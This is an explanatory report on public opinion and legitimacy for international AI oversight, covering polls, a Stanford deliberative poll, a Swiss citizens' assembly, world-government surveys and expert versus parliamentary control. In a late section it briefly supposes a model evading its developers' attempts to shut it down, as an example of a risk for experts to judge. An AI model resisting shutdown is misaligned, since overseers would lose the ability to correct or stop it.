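The election results do not show whether AI safety wins or loses votes. Democrats won their largest majorities in both houses since at least 2008, which Reuters attributed to high prices and an unpopular war. According to the Ukrainian news site NV, Trump publicly agreed with Vice President J.D. Vance that Republicans lost the election because of the war with Iran and the price of petrol. AI appears in neither explanation. Bores's defeat does not prove that AI safety loses elections, because too many other factors affect the result of a single race.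 A better test would compare candidates who promised strict AI rules with similar candidates in similar districts who did not.

Even if AI is becoming more important to voters, they feel its local effects most directly. A town can reject a data centre without a treaty, and an inspectorate for frontier AI would not address electricity bills. A treaty would also need a two-thirds majority in the US Senate, which in practice requires support from some Republicans, whose voters care most about America's lead in AI.

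If most people mildly favour international rules but few would choose a candidate over them, a president could negotiate an agreement with little risk of losing votes. Political scientists call this kind of public opinion a permissive consensus. It would probably last until opponents persuaded voters that the agreement would let China win the AI race.

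## What citizens conclude after deliberation: an American poll and a Swiss assembly

Opponents of an AI treaty would try to win voters over with arguments about costs and China. Polls give little idea of how well support would hold up against these arguments, because most respondents answer within seconds. In autumn 2025, two university projects gave people much more time. Stanford University had Americans discuss the proposals in Colorado's AI act, and a Swiss university asked 40 residents to draft proposals on AI over four days. The Swiss group called for new laws, a federal AI office and independent audits, but not for an international body.

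### What the Colorado act required

The Colorado act covers predictive systems, which help decide who gets a job or a flat, for example, rather than generative systems such as chatbots. It originally required developers and the organisations using predictive systems to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, an article by the privacy group EPIC, the organisations using the systems also had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact and report to the state's attorney general.

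A person who received an adverse decision could ask for the reasons, correct the data and, where feasible, appeal to a human, as the Future of Privacy Forum explained. The attorney general would enforce the act, and individuals could not sue under it.

Because these rules are binding, a deliberation on them can show whether people still want binding rules after studying the drawbacks, but not whether they would let international inspectors into a company that builds frontier AI.

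### How the deliberative poll worked

The poll took place in October 2025, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The participants, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, discussed AI at work, in medical care and in housing, as well as what rights consumers should have and what the law should require of companies that develop or use predictive systems. The control groups had 273 Americans and 67 Coloradans.

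The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling at Stanford in the 1980s. Participants answer a survey, read a balanced briefing, talk in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then answer the survey again (*DeliberationBench*, 2026). Respondents in the Maryland surveys of 2024 and 2025 also read a briefing and opposing arguments, but those surveys included no group discussion.

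Opinions can change during those weeks for reasons unrelated to the discussion, such as a scandal in the news. If the control group also answers twice, researchers can subtract its change:

effect of deliberation = change among participants − change in the control group

If support for compulsory impact assessments rises from 60% to 72% among participants and from 60% to 64% in the control group, deliberation accounts for 8 points of the participants' 12-point increase.

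The Stanford poll had too few participants to detect anything but large effects. If both national groups were simple random samples, a difference between them in the final survey would need to exceed about 9 points to rule out chance. For the two Colorado groups, the threshold is about 18 points. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more precise, but the Colorado sample is still too small to detect a modest change.

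The lab's summary of the poll includes neither the participants' arguments nor figures for how their opinions changed. Other deliberative polls give some idea of how much opinions can move and in which direction.

### How far opinions can move

In September 2019, 523 Americans met in Dallas for a deliberative poll called "America in One Room". *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026), a newspaper column that draws on a book by Fishkin, reports that support among Republicans for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40%. Many Republicans had worried about crime and unpaid taxes, and they learned that these immigrants pay considerable taxes and have low crime rates.

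Support among Democrats for a government-funded bond for every newborn child fell from 62% before deliberation to 21% afterwards. According to Fishkin, they had come to understand how much it would cost.

Support for an international AI agency could likewise fall if people decided that AI is less dangerous than they had thought, or that inspections would cost too much. Most polls on international AI rules have not mentioned a price, so their results are more comparable to the 62% than to the 21%. But the column presents some of the largest shifts from an event that Fishkin wanted to succeed, and opinion on most policies probably changed less.

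Stanford has also run deliberative polls on AI with technology companies. One, with Meta, involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, in 166 small groups. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that participants viewed AI more positively afterwards, especially those who had known little about it before. The attitudes of people who used AI and people who did not also became more similar.

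A better opinion of AI doesn't necessarily make people less willing to regulate it. In the Bryson Gillette survey, people who knew more about current AI were more likely to want strong regulation. The Swiss participants also ended up more favourable to AI, but they still proposed binding rules.

### How the Swiss organisers chose 40 people

The Swiss assembly took place at EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne. Its AI Center organised the event with the University of Geneva, and the association Demoscan designed the process and ran the discussions. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains how the members were selected.

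The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people aged 16 and over in French-speaking Switzerland, using addresses from the Federal Statistical Office. 734 people completed a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of them were willing to give up two weekends. The organisers then drew 40 people by lot, adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection so that the group would resemble the population in traits such as age, sex, education and political position. If someone declined, they drew a replacement in the same way.

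| Share of each group | Survey respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Participants (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the political left (0–3 on a scale to 10) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| On the political right (8–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The volunteers were more educated and less right-wing than the other respondents, and more of them lived in Vaud, where EPFL is located. The weighted draw partly corrected these differences.

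The selection did not correct for interest in AI. Only about one in ten people who received the letter answered the questionnaire, and one in forty volunteered for the assembly. The organisers suspect that the technical subject discouraged people who felt they knew too little. The questionnaire also gave them each volunteer's opinion of AI, but the report does not list this among the selection criteria. Using it would have been an easy way to ensure that enthusiasts and sceptics had their proper share of the seats.

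### Four days of work

On 1 November the participants agreed on rules for their discussions. They then heard an introduction to AI by Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, and talked with two members of the national parliament, one from the Greens and one from the Centre party. The next day they heard more expert talks, including another by Salathé. They began writing down the issues they thought most important, and after a preference vote they had eight clusters of issues.

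When they met again on 15 November, they merged some of the clusters and reduced the list to five issues. Five working groups each set objectives for one issue. On the last day the groups drafted proposals, and the whole assembly debated them and settled disagreements by vote. An editor changed the text on a large screen while everybody watched.

The final report contains 20 proposals, some for politicians and others for society at large. It does not include the votes, so readers cannot tell whether a proposal barely passed or had everybody's support.

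### Swiss rules and Swiss enforcers

Several of the proposals would need legislation or give a public body new tasks:

| Proposal | Who would act |
|---|---|
| A national AI strategy that respects human rights and Swiss values | A new federal office for AI and new technologies |
| Legislation on responsible AI, with checks on whether organisations comply with it | A specific independent audit body |
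| A tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses | Policymakers |
| Stronger copyright, within a national and international legal framework | Policymakers |
| Federal recognition for a label that certifies human creation | The federal authorities |
| More staff and money to fight cybercrime that AI makes worse | A federal task force of government, police and independent experts |

The participants evidently didn't want to rely on companies' promises. The audit body comes closest to an inspectorate, but the proposal leaves its powers open. It would check for ethical compliance and good practice, and the proposal also mentions a label, so the body could be anything from a strict regulator to the issuer of a voluntary quality mark. The proposal doesn't specify what would happen to a company that failed an audit.

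The assembly did not propose an international body. The closest it came was a proposal that mentions an international legal framework for copyright, and another that would strengthen international research. It also made no specific proposal on the most capable models, although 63% of those who answered the questionnaire were very concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. In the preamble, the assembly asks for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself, but none of its proposals specifies who would set or enforce them.

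The Swiss participants chose their own issues, so their list is better evidence of what people ask for unprompted than a poll is. It doesn't include an international agency, which suggests that the idea doesn't readily occur to people, at least in Switzerland.

But the Swiss assembly's members may not have opposed an international agency. Their first issue was the role of the state "in Switzerland", and they wrote for Swiss politicians, who cannot create one alone. Other assemblies have also addressed whoever convened them. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes 40 residents of Snohomish County, Washington, deliberating on how their county government should use AI. About 150 people from all 27 EU states recently gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, after discussions that included AI (The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards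 for democracy*).

The questionnaire answers point in the same direction as the assembly's proposals. Before the assembly met, the 734 respondents chose who should have the main responsibility for governing AI:

| Main responsibility for governing AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Swiss government | 31% |
| Don't know | 27% |
| Independent oversight bodies, such as NGOs or expert committees | 17% |
| European Union | 8% |
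| International organisations | 7% |
| Technology companies | 6% |

Only 7% of Swiss respondents put international organisations first, but 27% had high trust in bodies such as the UN or the World Health Organization to develop and use AI responsibly. Many Swiss people therefore seem to trust such organisations without wanting them in charge. By contrast, 76% of respondents across 47 countries told the University of Melbourne and KPMG that international law should regulate AI, but they could endorse several regulators at once, whereas the Swiss had to name one. Both results make sense if people see international rules as an addition to national ones.

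### What each format can show

A deliberative poll measures how much people change their minds, while an assembly produces a programme that its members agreed on together. The two methods therefore complement each other on the question of an international agency.

Suppose researchers ran a deliberative poll about an agency with the right to inspect data centres. They could report support before and after the discussion, and use a control group to test whether the discussion caused the change. Participants would answer individually, without having to side with the group. But they could only react to the agency that the researchers had designed. If most of them wanted inspections without a great-power veto, or only after China had joined, the researchers would learn this only if they had thought to ask.

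An assembly could write those conditions into its proposals, but it cannot show how many people changed their minds or why. The Swiss report says that participants viewed AI more favourably at the end, a statistically significant shift, but it does not compare them with a control group. A national debate at the time, or simply enjoying a fortnight of discussion, could have had the same effect.

Assemblies also tend to choose wording that everyone can accept. The Swiss proposal for a strategy that respects "Swiss values" lists neutrality, humanitarianism, democracy, peace and diplomacy. Few people would vote against any of these, and the proposal has no guidance on what to do when they conflict.

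### Can 40 people speak for a country?

Critics often say that such groups are too small, and a narrow vote in one is poor evidence of what a majority of the population would think. If the population were evenly divided on a proposal, at least 24 members of a random group of 40 would still support it about 13% of the time. If 36 of the 40 agreed, however, the 95% confidence interval for support in the population would run from about 77% to 96%, a clear majority even at the low end.

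Even that calculation is too generous, because it treats the votes as 40 independent judgements, but the participants heard the same experts and spent four days persuading each other. One eloquent member might have persuaded the rest, and a second assembly of 40 might have reached a different conclusion. The Meta forum handled this problem better because it had 166 separate groups, so each participant could influence only a tiny part of the result.

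Supporters of deliberation want to include many more people by replacing human moderators with software. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* connects this to an older plan for a "Deliberation Day", when the whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before an election. Participants seem to find the software good enough. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment on Stanford's platform in which participants rated AI-moderated groups as highly as human-moderated ones on several points, such as whether the discussion was valuable and considered opposing arguments.

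Good ratings show that people enjoyed the discussion and thought it fair, but not that a thousand groups weighed the evidence as carefully as a few groups with skilled moderators would have. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), proper deliberation needs conditions such as relevant information, a roughly equal chance to speak and a focus on the common good, which organisers have found hard to meet at scale. Using AI to moderate a discussion about restricting AI companies would also give sceptics an easy reason to reject the outcome.

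### Who writes the briefing

Whoever runs a deliberation chooses the experts, the briefing and usually the question. The Swiss participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and the moderators at 10.1. These scores are high, but people who hear only some of the arguments can't easily tell which ones are missing.

The assembly asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL first among its examples, followed by other universities and Apertus, a Swiss language model. EPFL's AI Center had organised, hosted and partly paid for the event, and one of its professors had introduced the subject, including Swiss AI initiatives. The participants may well have reached the same view elsewhere, since 57% of the survey respondents had high trust in universities on AI, more than in any other institution. Still, the recommendation would have been more convincing if the organiser had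 no stake in research funding.

Companies have a more obvious interest. *Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects*, by Malkin and Alnemr, examines projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. In the forum with Meta, people considered whether chatbots should seem human and whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them. The published list of topics does not include whether an outside body should inspect Meta. A company can therefore run a fair discussion and still leave out uncomfortable questions about its own oversight.

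Deliberative polls use balanced briefings and competing experts to reduce the problem. Stanford's national poll also took its proposals from an existing law, which gave the organisers less freedom to choose convenient questions. Members of an assembly can choose the issues themselves, as the Swiss did. For a deliberation on an international agency, organisers could let supporters and opponents of the agency each pick half the experts and approve the briefing together.

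### Nobody has to act on the results

Most deliberative experiments have stayed small and have rarely led institutions to respond, according to *The Algorithmic Hand* (2025), an essay aimed at improving them. Politics can also overtake a deliberation quickly, as happened with the Colorado act. In December 2025, two months after the Stanford poll, an executive order criticised state laws on algorithmic discrimination. A federal lawsuit also challenged the act, and a court halted its enforcement because the act was likely to be replaced, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

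The replacement removed the duty of care, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. It kept some consumer rights, including the right to correct wrong data and, in certain cases, to have a human review a decision. The American Civil Liberties Union and Colorado's Chamber of Commerce both supported the bill, while critics complained that it was written in private, according to Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* (2026). Legislators did not have to consider what Stanford's participants thought of the original rules.

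The Swiss proposals have no legal force either, and EPFL calls them a working basis for further discussion. The participants seem to have anticipated that politicians might not act on them, because one proposal would have citizens help check whether politicians carry out AI strategies.

A government can commit itself more closely to the result of a deliberation by running it. California did this after the Los Angeles fires of 2025, when more than 900 people affected used a state platform to agree on a recovery plan. In 2026 the state turned to the economic effects of AI, with a survey open to everyone and then video discussions among a random sample. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026), a commentary by people involved in the programme, the fire plan is already influencing decisions on building standards and permits. But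 a state can act much more easily on rebuilding a neighbourhood than on the pace of AI development.

Another approach is to give companies a financial reason to follow the citizens' decision. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans. After three months of training, they would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI model should follow. Companies could ignore all three but would then lose access to federal contracts. This would give citizens influence without a new regulator, but the AI experts from government and industry who prepare the training would still have a lot of power.

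A government's promise to act would affect how much a deliberation achieves. Whether deliberation gives citizens the right to decide for everyone else is a separate question, about legitimacy.

### Has the world deliberated on AI?

No global citizens' assembly on AI seems to have met by December 2026, so none has given its view on international oversight. Several groups have proposed such an assembly, and the experience needed to run one exists. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part in a Stanford deliberative poll on bullying and harassment in the metaverse. In November 2025, according to Stanford FSI, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about how companies should develop and deploy AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf.

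A standing Global Citizens' Assembly launched in September 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others, according to Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*. But when 105 people from around the world began work in January 2026, their subject was food and climate change, as Bürgerrat's *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026) reports.

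Plans for involving citizens in AI governance differ in how much power citizens would have. A commentary in Fortune (2023) imagined a global assembly that would set limits for AI and local assemblies that would turn them into policy. Democracy Without Borders published a suggestion to add a worldwide citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board, or to replace the board with one. In Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), a British group offered five options, including a more modest one in which citizens would comment on scientific reports and summits.

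The plan closest to the UN is the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance. It published its white paper on 6 July 2026, as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. People from Connected by Data, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the ISWE Foundation and a university wrote the paper, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). In September the campaign was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

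### Citizens as witnesses to a slowdown

In the most ambitious argument, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Each prefers the stag but gives up on it if the others seem unreliable.

In an invented example with two countries, a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each, racing ahead is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country that thinks its rival will slow down with probability p can expect 4p from slowing down too, so it should do so only if p is above 75%. The countries therefore need only better evidence about each other to slow down together, even if neither becomes more generous.

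Landemore and Tang conclude that the countries need verification and a witness that all sides believe, but not a single world power to control AI. They don't think evaluators who are hired by AI companies and use the companies' own risk thresholds can reassure a rival government. They therefore propose an independent worldwide citizens' assembly.

Their conclusion depends on the stag hunt being the right model. If racing while the rival slows down has a payoff of 5, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, and more trust won't help. Penalties would be needed to stop it from racing, which strengthens the case for an international agency with enforcement powers. Some of the Americans who told pollsters that no other country should get ahead may value winning this much.

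Ordinary citizens also cannot see what happens in a data centre. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are good at setting values and acceptable risks, and at reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly. They lack the speed and expertise to investigate a technical incident or manage an emergency, though they can set limits for officials in advance. On this view, a global assembly could decide when inspectors may enter a company and later judge how they used that power, but it could not replace the inspectors. Members from authoritarian countries might also hesitate to contradict their governments, which would make the assembly's account of events less credible.

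Some advocates prefer to start deliberation locally. DemocracyNext points out that AI in healthcare or education affects places differently and that people's values differ. That is a good reason to deliberate locally about a hospital's software, but it is less persuasive for frontier AI, because a model that one country considers acceptable could harm people in another.

Time may be the biggest obstacle. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* calls for in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, ending in a global assembly, but expresses doubt that a few years remain to do this. The Global Citizens' Assembly took 16 months from its launch to its first session on food. An AI assembly launched today on the same schedule would first meet in April 2028, almost a year after the next UN dialogue on AI in New York.

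## What public support can do for the legitimacy of AI rules

Public support can make a treaty easier to negotiate and harder to abandon. It may also be part of what entitles an authority to rule, but that is a moral claim and needs its own argument. Even if 77% of Americans want a treaty on large-scale AI, for example, that does not give anyone the right to inspect an AI company. Writers on AI governance use the word "legitimacy" for both the practical benefit and the moral entitlement, so the two are easy to confuse.

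### Belief in an authority and the right to rule

In surveys, legitimacy usually means people's belief that an institution has the right to rule. Researchers often measure it by asking how much confidence people have in the institution. In philosophy, legitimacy more often means that the institution has that right, whatever people think.

The public can see an institution as legitimate when it isn't, or the reverse. An international AI agency might be popular only because its member states hide its mistakes, while an honest and careful agency might lose the public's confidence after a false rumour that it sells trade secrets. The first agency would then score higher in a poll.

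Both kinds of legitimacy can come from citizens' say in making the rules, from fair procedure and from good results. Citizens have a say, for instance, when they elect the parliament that ratifies an AI treaty, or when an assembly chosen by lot decides how much risk a new model may pose.

Once the agency starts work, a company may accept a decision it dislikes if it has had a fair hearing. If the agency accuses a company of hiding a training run, the company should see the evidence, have a chance to answer it, and be able to appeal to somebody who did not bring the accusation. American and Chinese companies should get the same treatment.

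An AI agency would struggle to earn trust through good results, because voters don't notice a disaster that never happened. If its inspectors discovered that a model would help amateurs make a pathogen, and the developer fixed this before release, voters would notice only the delay. The agency would probably depend more on giving citizens a say and following fair procedures than does an institution such as a pension fund, whose results people can see.

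### Is AI policy out of line with what people want?

Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules are more likely to win trust, secure compliance and last if they match citizens' preferences, and that they risk protest and weak implementation if they don't. On average, their respondents favoured safety, government control and, slightly, international rules. They conclude that current policy is misaligned in three ways. The major powers pursue different models, several of which differ from what the public wants, and governments have short-term reasons to promote innovation while people worry about long-term risks.

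In their view, the European Union's approach comes closest to what the public wants. The US approach, which they describe as national, led by industry and focused on innovation, resembles the least popular of the eight designs they tested. The White House accord of September 2026, in which AI executives agreed to regulate themselves, fits this description, but the state laws in California, New York and Illinois do not. China's policy combines state control, which people tend to like, with rapid innovation and national rules.

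This argument works only partly for the United States. Among Americans, the gap between the most and least popular designs is about 20 points. Safety accounts for 16.8 of those points, the choice of government over firms for 2.8, and international rules for 0.4. A national safety law that the government wrote and enforced would therefore remove almost all of the mismatch without an international body.

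For China, the argument mostly fails. Lundgren and Tallberg compare Chinese policy with the average for all seven countries, but a Chinese ministry needs compliance from people in China. Chinese respondents preferred government to firms and national to international rules, and they barely distinguished between safety and innovation (a difference of 1.3 points). So a national, state-run policy that favours innovation is within about a point of their preferred design. China's government has also proposed international AI bodies, so calling its policy national is a simplification.

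Even the least popular design scored above the neutral midpoint. People may have a favourite and still tolerate the alternatives, so adopting a less popular design won't necessarily lead to resistance.

Levels of trust also fit the argument only loosely. Americans came last in the Ipsos survey on trust in government to regulate AI, as one would expect if US policy were badly out of line with public preferences. But fewer than half of Germans and French people trusted their governments either, even though the EU's AI Act resembles the most popular design.

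### Are popular rules better obeyed?

The seven-country experiment measured preferences, not behaviour. For the link to compliance, Lundgren and Tallberg cite six earlier works, ranging from Swiss energy policy to international law. One of them, Chilton and Linos's *Preferences and Compliance with International Law*, instead reviews experiments on whether law changes what people want.

The theory behind these experiments is that after a country signs a treaty, citizens who learn that a policy would break it become more likely to oppose that policy, and the government complies to avoid losing votes. The evidence that opinion changes is fairly good in the United States, where telling people what international law requires moves opinion towards the law by 4 to 20 percentage points. Results in other countries are more mixed, with some backlash where international law is highly politicised.

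Chilton and Linos consider it unclear whether such shifts in opinion change policy, because voters may not care enough for politicians to respond. AI regulation probably has this problem, since voters rank it well below the cost of living. The review also suggests that precise law moves opinion more than vague law, which is useful for anyone drafting an AI treaty. Voters can easily tell whether a government has broken a duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but not whether it has broken a promise to develop AI responsibly.

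Laboratory experiments come closer to testing obedience. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman found that a policy increased cooperation more when participants had chosen it by vote than when the experimenters imposed it. Groups that vote for a rule may already contain more cooperative people, so the researchers had to separate the effect of voting from that of who voted. One way to do this is to have a computer override some votes at random, then compare people who voted the same way.

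This problem also comes up in *Democracy and compliance in public goods games* (2020), an experiment in which people decide how much to pay towards something that benefits the whole group. A rule requires them to contribute, but the penalty for breaking it is too weak to deter anyone. Contributions were higher when people had democratically chosen the rule. This could be because the rule itself works, because cooperative people vote for such rules, or because people learn from the vote that others are willing to pay, rather than because having a say makes people more likely to obey.

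People also seem more willing to follow rules that were chosen fairly. In an experiment reported in *Corrupted Votes and Rule Compliance* (Apffelstaedt and Freundt, 2022), people distributed income according to rules that a majority had elected. Those who experienced vote buying or were denied a vote were less willing to follow the rules afterwards. People might react the same way to an AI law that companies seem to have bought with donations, though the experiment did not test this.

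In all three experiments, the people who voted also had to obey the result. AI rules mainly bind companies and governments, not most of the citizens who support them. If taking part in a decision makes people respect it, the experiments support letting AI companies help write the rules more than they support consulting the public, though the companies might then write rules that suit themselves.

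Public support can still affect compliance indirectly. Citizens can elect governments that keep funding the inspectors, and an engineer who considers the rules fair may be more willing to report a breach. Sargent and colleagues argue that people may resist even technically sound oversight if they distrust the body in charge. That is plausible, but none of this research compares compliance with popular and unpopular AI rules.

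### Who would accept a world government

A world government would take far more power from states than any AI agency would. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) reports surveys about the idea of more than 42,000 people in 17 countries, conducted between 2017 and 2021. The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the proposal. One mentioned a world government without describing it, and another described a democratic one that would represent people worldwide "through free and fair elections or other ways of citizen participation".

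Another version had "the right and the power" to deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. In 2021 the researchers added versions that used the coronavirus pandemic as the example of a global issue. Respondents chose from six answers ranging from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no neutral option.

| World government | Support, each country counting equally | Support, countries weighted by population |
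|---|---|---|
| Not described | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Limited to global issues such as COVID-19 | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues such as COVID-19 | 72% | 74% |

The proposal for a world government with no further description lost when each country counted equally and won when the researchers weighted countries by population. China and India have about two-thirds of the combined population of the 17 countries, so their respondents largely determine the weighted result. An international AI agency would face the same choice when allocating votes on its board, between one vote per country, which would favour small states, and votes by population, which would favour China and India.

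The United States was the exception, with majorities rejecting every version. Opposition to the undescribed government was highest, at 70%, and opposition to one that was democratic and limited to global issues was lowest, at 55%. The 55% figure is uncertain because only 1,063 Americans took part and nearly a third of them did not answer the question. If the four groups were about the same size, fewer than 200 people judged each version. That gives a margin of error of about 7 points, so American support for the most detailed version could be slightly above half.

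Wording probably matters too. Ghassim and Pauli mention other surveys in which most Americans supported a "supranational organization" with the power to make binding decisions on global problems, so the term "world government" may put Americans off more than the powers such a body would have.

### What this suggests for a body limited to AI

With each country weighted equally, support for a world government rose by 19 points if it was democratic and by 18 if it was limited to global issues. Both together added only 21. Perhaps both features reduce the same fear, of a ruler with unlimited power. The philosopher Immanuel Kant warned in the 18th century that a world government could become a "soulless despotism". If this explanation is right, an AI agency would get much of the gain in support by having a narrow task.

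An international oversight agency would need a narrow remit. Software in cars, hospitals and schools increasingly contains AI, so an agency responsible for all AI could end up regulating a large part of daily life. A treaty that covered only models above a stated level of capability would reassure the public more.

The experiment probably overstates how much people would support a real institution. The longer descriptions included attractive phrases such as "international peace" but no costs or counterarguments. The democratic version limited to global issues had 69% support, but 28 percentage points of that came from people who only "somewhat" supported it.

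Respondents also did not have to choose between global and national control. About 71% of Chinese respondents supported that same version, but Chinese respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment preferred national AI rules when they had the choice. People can accept a global authority for problems that cross borders without thinking that AI is one of those problems.

Support was generally stronger in countries that were more populous, poorer, less free or less powerful. These traits overlap, and 17 countries are too few to separate their effects reliably. Rich and poor countries differed more over the democratic feature than over the limit to global issues. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people in rich countries may fear that a global majority would redistribute their wealth. An AI agency that could only set and check safety standards would give them less to fear than one that could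 also tax AI companies or share out their profits.

### Leaving the rules to experts

Some people object that public opinion should have no role in technical rules. Whether a model can help someone build a weapon, or can evade its developers' attempts to shut it down, does not depend on how many people believe it can. An agency that followed opinion could investigate imaginary dangers and miss real ones.

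Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, adds that public debate exaggerates both the threats and the abilities of AI, and that the technology develops faster than democracies can deliberate. Most people also do not know of any AI law or policy in their own country.

Experts who can estimate a risk have no special authority on how much risk others should bear. Suppose inspectors estimate that a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling a mass killing, but that it will probably speed up cancer research. Two equally competent inspectors could agree on these estimates but still disagree on whether to allow the model.

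Ter-Minassian cites the COVID-19 lockdowns as a case where expertise had to override public opinion. The lockdowns also show the limits of expertise. Epidemiologists could estimate how far a lockdown would slow infections, but deciding whether this was worth closing schools took more than epidemiology.

Ordinary people can deal with technical subjects if they get time and help. In France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, which began in 2019, 150 people chosen by lot worked with experts over seven sessions and produced 149 proposals. Some participants felt that the experts were steering them. The president had promised to pass on the proposals "without a filter", but the government's 2021 climate law weakened several of the main ones.

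Brazil held hearings and consultations on its AI bill but did not convene a citizens' panel, and it is unclear how much the public's contributions changed the text. An AI agency could avoid such doubts by publishing its response to each main recommendation.

Ter-Minassian favours combining expertise with public participation. For an international body, this could mean that a political council, advised by citizens, sets the acceptable level of risk, while experts design and apply the tests. The experts could halt a dangerous release at once and justify their decision afterwards. They would still make some value judgements, because a stricter test stops more dangerous models but also delays more harmless ones.

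### Leaving the rules to elected parliaments

Others would accept public control but only through national parliaments. Members of parliament debate the exact text, weigh it against other needs, vote on the record and can lose their seats, whereas survey respondents commit to nothing and bear no responsibility if a policy fails. American voters could not remove officials in Geneva who made binding AI rules. The worry is greatest if an international agency could extend its own powers, for instance by lowering the threshold above which it may inspect a model.

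Parliaments can, however, authorise an international body by ratifying the treaty that creates it. On this view, the body would be illegitimate only if it went beyond what the parliaments had agreed to.

An AI model developed in California could harm people in Kenya, who have no vote for the US Congress. Ghassim and Pauli explain that supporters of "cosmopolitan democracy" argue citizens need democratic control at the global level when decisions made there shape their lives. National parliaments can't fully provide this, because each answers only to its own voters.

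If only freely elected parliaments can authorise AI rules, China's ratification could not give an agency legitimate power over Chinese companies, but an agency without China would leave out one of the two leading AI powers. Defenders of parliaments could say that a government's consent is enough where there are no free elections, but that argument relies on the consent of states, which is a different principle from the consent of voters.

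A body designed to meet this objection would have a fixed list of powers, and national parliaments would have to approve any extension. The treaty could also expire after ten years unless members renewed it. Countries would keep control of whatever they could handle alone, such as rules for hospital software, and the body would deal only with risks that cross borders. National regulators could apply its standards, as they do with ICAO's. This would reassure parliaments but give up some of the independent checking that makes the IAEA useful.

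### A popular body that answers to nobody

An agency could have a ratified treaty, expert staff and majority public support and still be unaccountable in practice. An institution is accountable if somebody can demand an explanation from it and impose consequences, and approval in a poll doesn't give anyone those powers. An agency that inspects secret AI projects would be especially hard to hold to account, because outsiders could see little of its evidence.

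The people who run such a body may also overestimate how much others trust it. Surveys between 2017 and 2019 compared the public in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States with 599 leaders in politics, business, the media, research and civil society. Both groups rated their confidence in six international organisations, including the UN and the World Health Organization, on a scale from 0 to 3. The leaders averaged 1.8 and the public 1.4. The gap was largest for the UN, at 0.6 points. The Philippines was the only country where the leaders were less confident than the public, and the difference there was slight.

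The gap in confidence was just as large for national governments, so it does not prove that international organisations are unusually remote. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance*, found that citizens' belief in the legitimacy of these organisations varies by country, organisation and period but shows no long-term decline.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, well-off professionals did not differ significantly from other people in their views on international AI rules. But these professionals were not necessarily leaders, and people can prefer international rules without having confidence in the organisation that makes them. A gap between leaders and the public might appear only after an AI agency had begun to make decisions.

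People often judge international organisations by how much they trust their own government. Among Americans, though, trust in one was unrelated to trust in the other. So their widespread distrust of the US government on AI would not necessarily turn them against an international agency, but it would not lead them to support one either.

UN support may also persuade elites more than the general public. Chilton and Linos describe an experiment in Pakistan in which elites became much more favourable to proposals on women's rights when they learned that the UN supported them. But in Turkey, arguments from international law provoked a backlash, mainly among the least educated. UN support for an AI treaty could therefore reassure the diplomats who negotiate it but not the voters in their countries.

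To make an AI agency accountable, its members could require it to publish inspection reports with trade secrets removed, pay for an independent auditor, and let citizens as well as governments file complaints. They would also need a way to dismiss its director. If a simple majority of states could do this at any time, a country about to be found in breach could gather votes to remove the director. A fixed term, with dismissal only for serious misconduct, would protect the director from this, but it would also keep an incompetent one in office.
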